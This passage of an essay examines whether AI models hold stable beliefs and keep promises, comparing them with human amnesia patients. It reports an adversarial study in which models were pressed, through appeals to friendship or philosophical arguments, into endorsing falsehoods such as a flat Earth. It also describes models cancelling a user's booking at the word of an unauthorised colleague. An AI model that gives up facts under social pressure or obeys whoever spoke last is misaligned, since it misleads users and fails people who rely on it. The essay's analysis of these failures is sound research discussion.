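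The philosopher Grace Helton argues that nobody really believes something unless they can change their mind about it in response to evidence, which a model with fixed weights apparently can't do. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that a model can change its mind within a conversation, for example when a user corrects it, and that people also often forget what they have learned. But they accept that, on Helton's argument, models might still have only temporary beliefs. A model's commitments would then be temporary too. It could accept a correction and act on it for the rest of the conversation, but the tendency that made the correction necessary would stay the same.

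When the weights do change, they may change all at once. A company may replace one version with another that has different values, and some systems switch models in the middle of a conversation. Patients can also change suddenly, as K.C. did after his accident. But no one chose his new character, and if he had borrowed money the week before, he would still have owed it. A new version of a model behaves as it does largely because its developers wanted something different, and it has access to the old version's promises only if software supplies them. A better human comparison is a new office manager who inherits her predecessor's files. She can honour his promises if he wrote them down, but her staff would be unwise to assume she will interpret them as he did.

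### Whether models hold their positions under pressure

Ruth gives the same answer about the birds whoever asks her. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) tested whether models have stable convictions by pressing sixteen of them to give up five plain truths, among them that the Earth is round and that 2 + 2 = 4. Eight were available in October 2025, and the other eight were successors available in February 2026. The researchers appealed to friendship, argued that a model only repeats its training data, and used the model's earlier concessions against it, but they offered no evidence against the truths. They counted a model as giving way if it endorsed the falsehood or openly suspended judgement.

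Every model gave way on at least one path. The older ones typically lasted three to eight turns, and appeals to friendship or trust were enough. Such an appeal also worked on a newer model, DeepSeek Reasoner V3.2, which declared that the Earth is flat when the user asked it to take a risk "just between us". Some other newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted such appeals but gave way to philosophical arguments. They conceded first that they couldn't independently check their own reasoning, and then that they therefore had no right to reject any particular claim. A person in the same position could admit to having no answer to the argument and still maintain that two and two are four.

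The results show that such failures happen, but not how often, because a model that gave way in one of five runs gets the same mark as one that gave way in all five. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the conversation stops when a model gives way or always continues for twenty turns. Sokol and colleagues didn't test people, some of whom might also agree to almost anything after twenty such turns, perhaps just to end the conversation. Models released since February 2026 may do better, as the second group did.

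Giving up a fact is also different from breaking a promise, but the two failures may have something in common. In the company chat experiment, two of the stronger models usually dropped Alice's booking when a colleague who had no right to cancel it told them not to bother. They gave way to whoever had spoken last, as Harold may do with his children.

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Agent Identity Evals*, measured how far an agent drifts from its starting description when no one is trying to change it. They gave a model a description of the agent it was to be, had it talk with another model, and repeatedly asked it to describe itself. They converted each self-description into numbers that represent its meaning and compared it with the original description. The self-descriptions became less similar to the original as the conversation went on. This could mean that the agent's aims had changed,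 or just that it had more to talk about.

Perrier and Bennett also propose a score for recovery after a disturbance:

R = 1 − (distance from the original after correction) / (distance from the original before correction)

with negative results counted as zero. If a misleading message moves an agent's description 0.4 away from the original and a correction brings it back to 0.1, R is 1 − 0.1/0.4, or 0.75. This would be a useful measure of how well reminders work.

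Their score for persistence across sessions is less useful. For each pair of successive sessions, it divides the change in the agent's self-description by the largest difference between any two sessions and subtracts the result from one. The score is the average over all the pairs. If an agent alternates between two almost identical descriptions for ten sessions, every change is as large as the largest, so it scores about 0. If another agent keeps one set of values for five sessions and the opposite set for the next five, its description changes in only one of the nine pairs, so it scores 8/9, or about 0.89. A user who wanted an agent to keep its word would prefer the first agent, despite its lower score.

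### Complete records that others can edit

Some differences favour the model. Software can keep every word of a conversation, whereas Anna remembers only the gist of what her father said at lunch. If Alice and an assistant disagree about whether it promised her a room for Thursday or Friday, they can check the transcript. Developers can also have a program trigger a reminder at nine and check that the message went out. They can give an agent more storage or better search, but nobody can make similar improvements to a damaged hippocampus. J.C. took about a decade to build his system of alarms and notes, but a developer can install a similar one in every copy of an agent at once.

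The record's reliability, however, depends on the people who control it. Perrier and Bennett (2025) point out in *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents* that the history someone puts back into a model's context can lose passages or change order. A summary that shortens "I'll book it unless Alice cancels" to "I'll book it" leaves out Alice's right to cancel. A patient's notebook has the same weakness, but he can check a forged note against whatever he still knows about himself and his family. A model may have only the altered text and its general training to judge by.

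Operators can also restore software to an earlier state, which has no close human equivalent. If an operator restores Monday's backup on Wednesday, a promise the agent made on Tuesday disappears from its store, along with any sign that something is missing. Anna's father at least knows that he forgets, and can ask her whether he promised anything. An agent could also check for missing promises if its developers kept a separate log of them that wasn't affected by restoring a backup, and gave Alice a copy.

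### Respect, standing and reliance

Anna has several reasons to hold her father to his word. She has stayed in for his call, so she is relying on him. She also respects him as someone who can make a binding promise and who would want to know that he was about to let her down. By expecting the call, she helps keep him in his place in the family, which Lindemann calls holding a person in his identity.

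People can rely on what a model says it will do, just as they rely on a person's promise. If a user doesn't set her own alarm because an assistant said it would wake her, she may miss her train whether or not the assistant has a mind. This is reason enough to demand that companies ensure their assistants do what they say they will, and courts can sometimes hold companies liable when they fail to.

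Respect is harder to extend to a model because it requires someone to respect. Beckmann and Butlin report an argument that nothing can be harmed or benefited unless its desires are reasonably coherent, so the instability of models is a problem here too. They also stress that nobody could protect a model's interests until researchers had identified which entity has them. If a virtual instance has them, reminding it of a promise made in another conversation may not benefit it. These doubts make respect a much weaker reason for holding a model to its word than for ringing Anna's father, though they don't prove that models have no interests.

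Companies also make commitments, although they have no feelings to hurt. Perrier and Bennett note that a corporation keeps its identity through stable institutions such as the law. People could in principle give an AI agent a similar standing, with a name and a public record of its promises. But a company also has money to pay damages and directors who can answer questions. An agent without money or directors would have standing only in the sense that people knew how often it did what it said it would do.

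If reliance is the only reason that applies, people can treat a model's promises more strictly in some ways and more casually in others. It would be unfair to blame Anna's father for an alarm that failed, but it isn't unfair to a chatbot to insist that it never miss a reminder. But a promise no longer matters if nobody relies on it. Under Scanlon's theory, the friend who never repays loans seemed to get off too lightly, because the lender expected nothing from him. The same result is easier to accept for a chatbot that says "I promise to be more careful" to a user who doesn't believe it. Tearing up the note by the telephone would wrong Anna's father as well as Anna, whereas deleting an agent's list of promises would wrong only the people who were counting on them.
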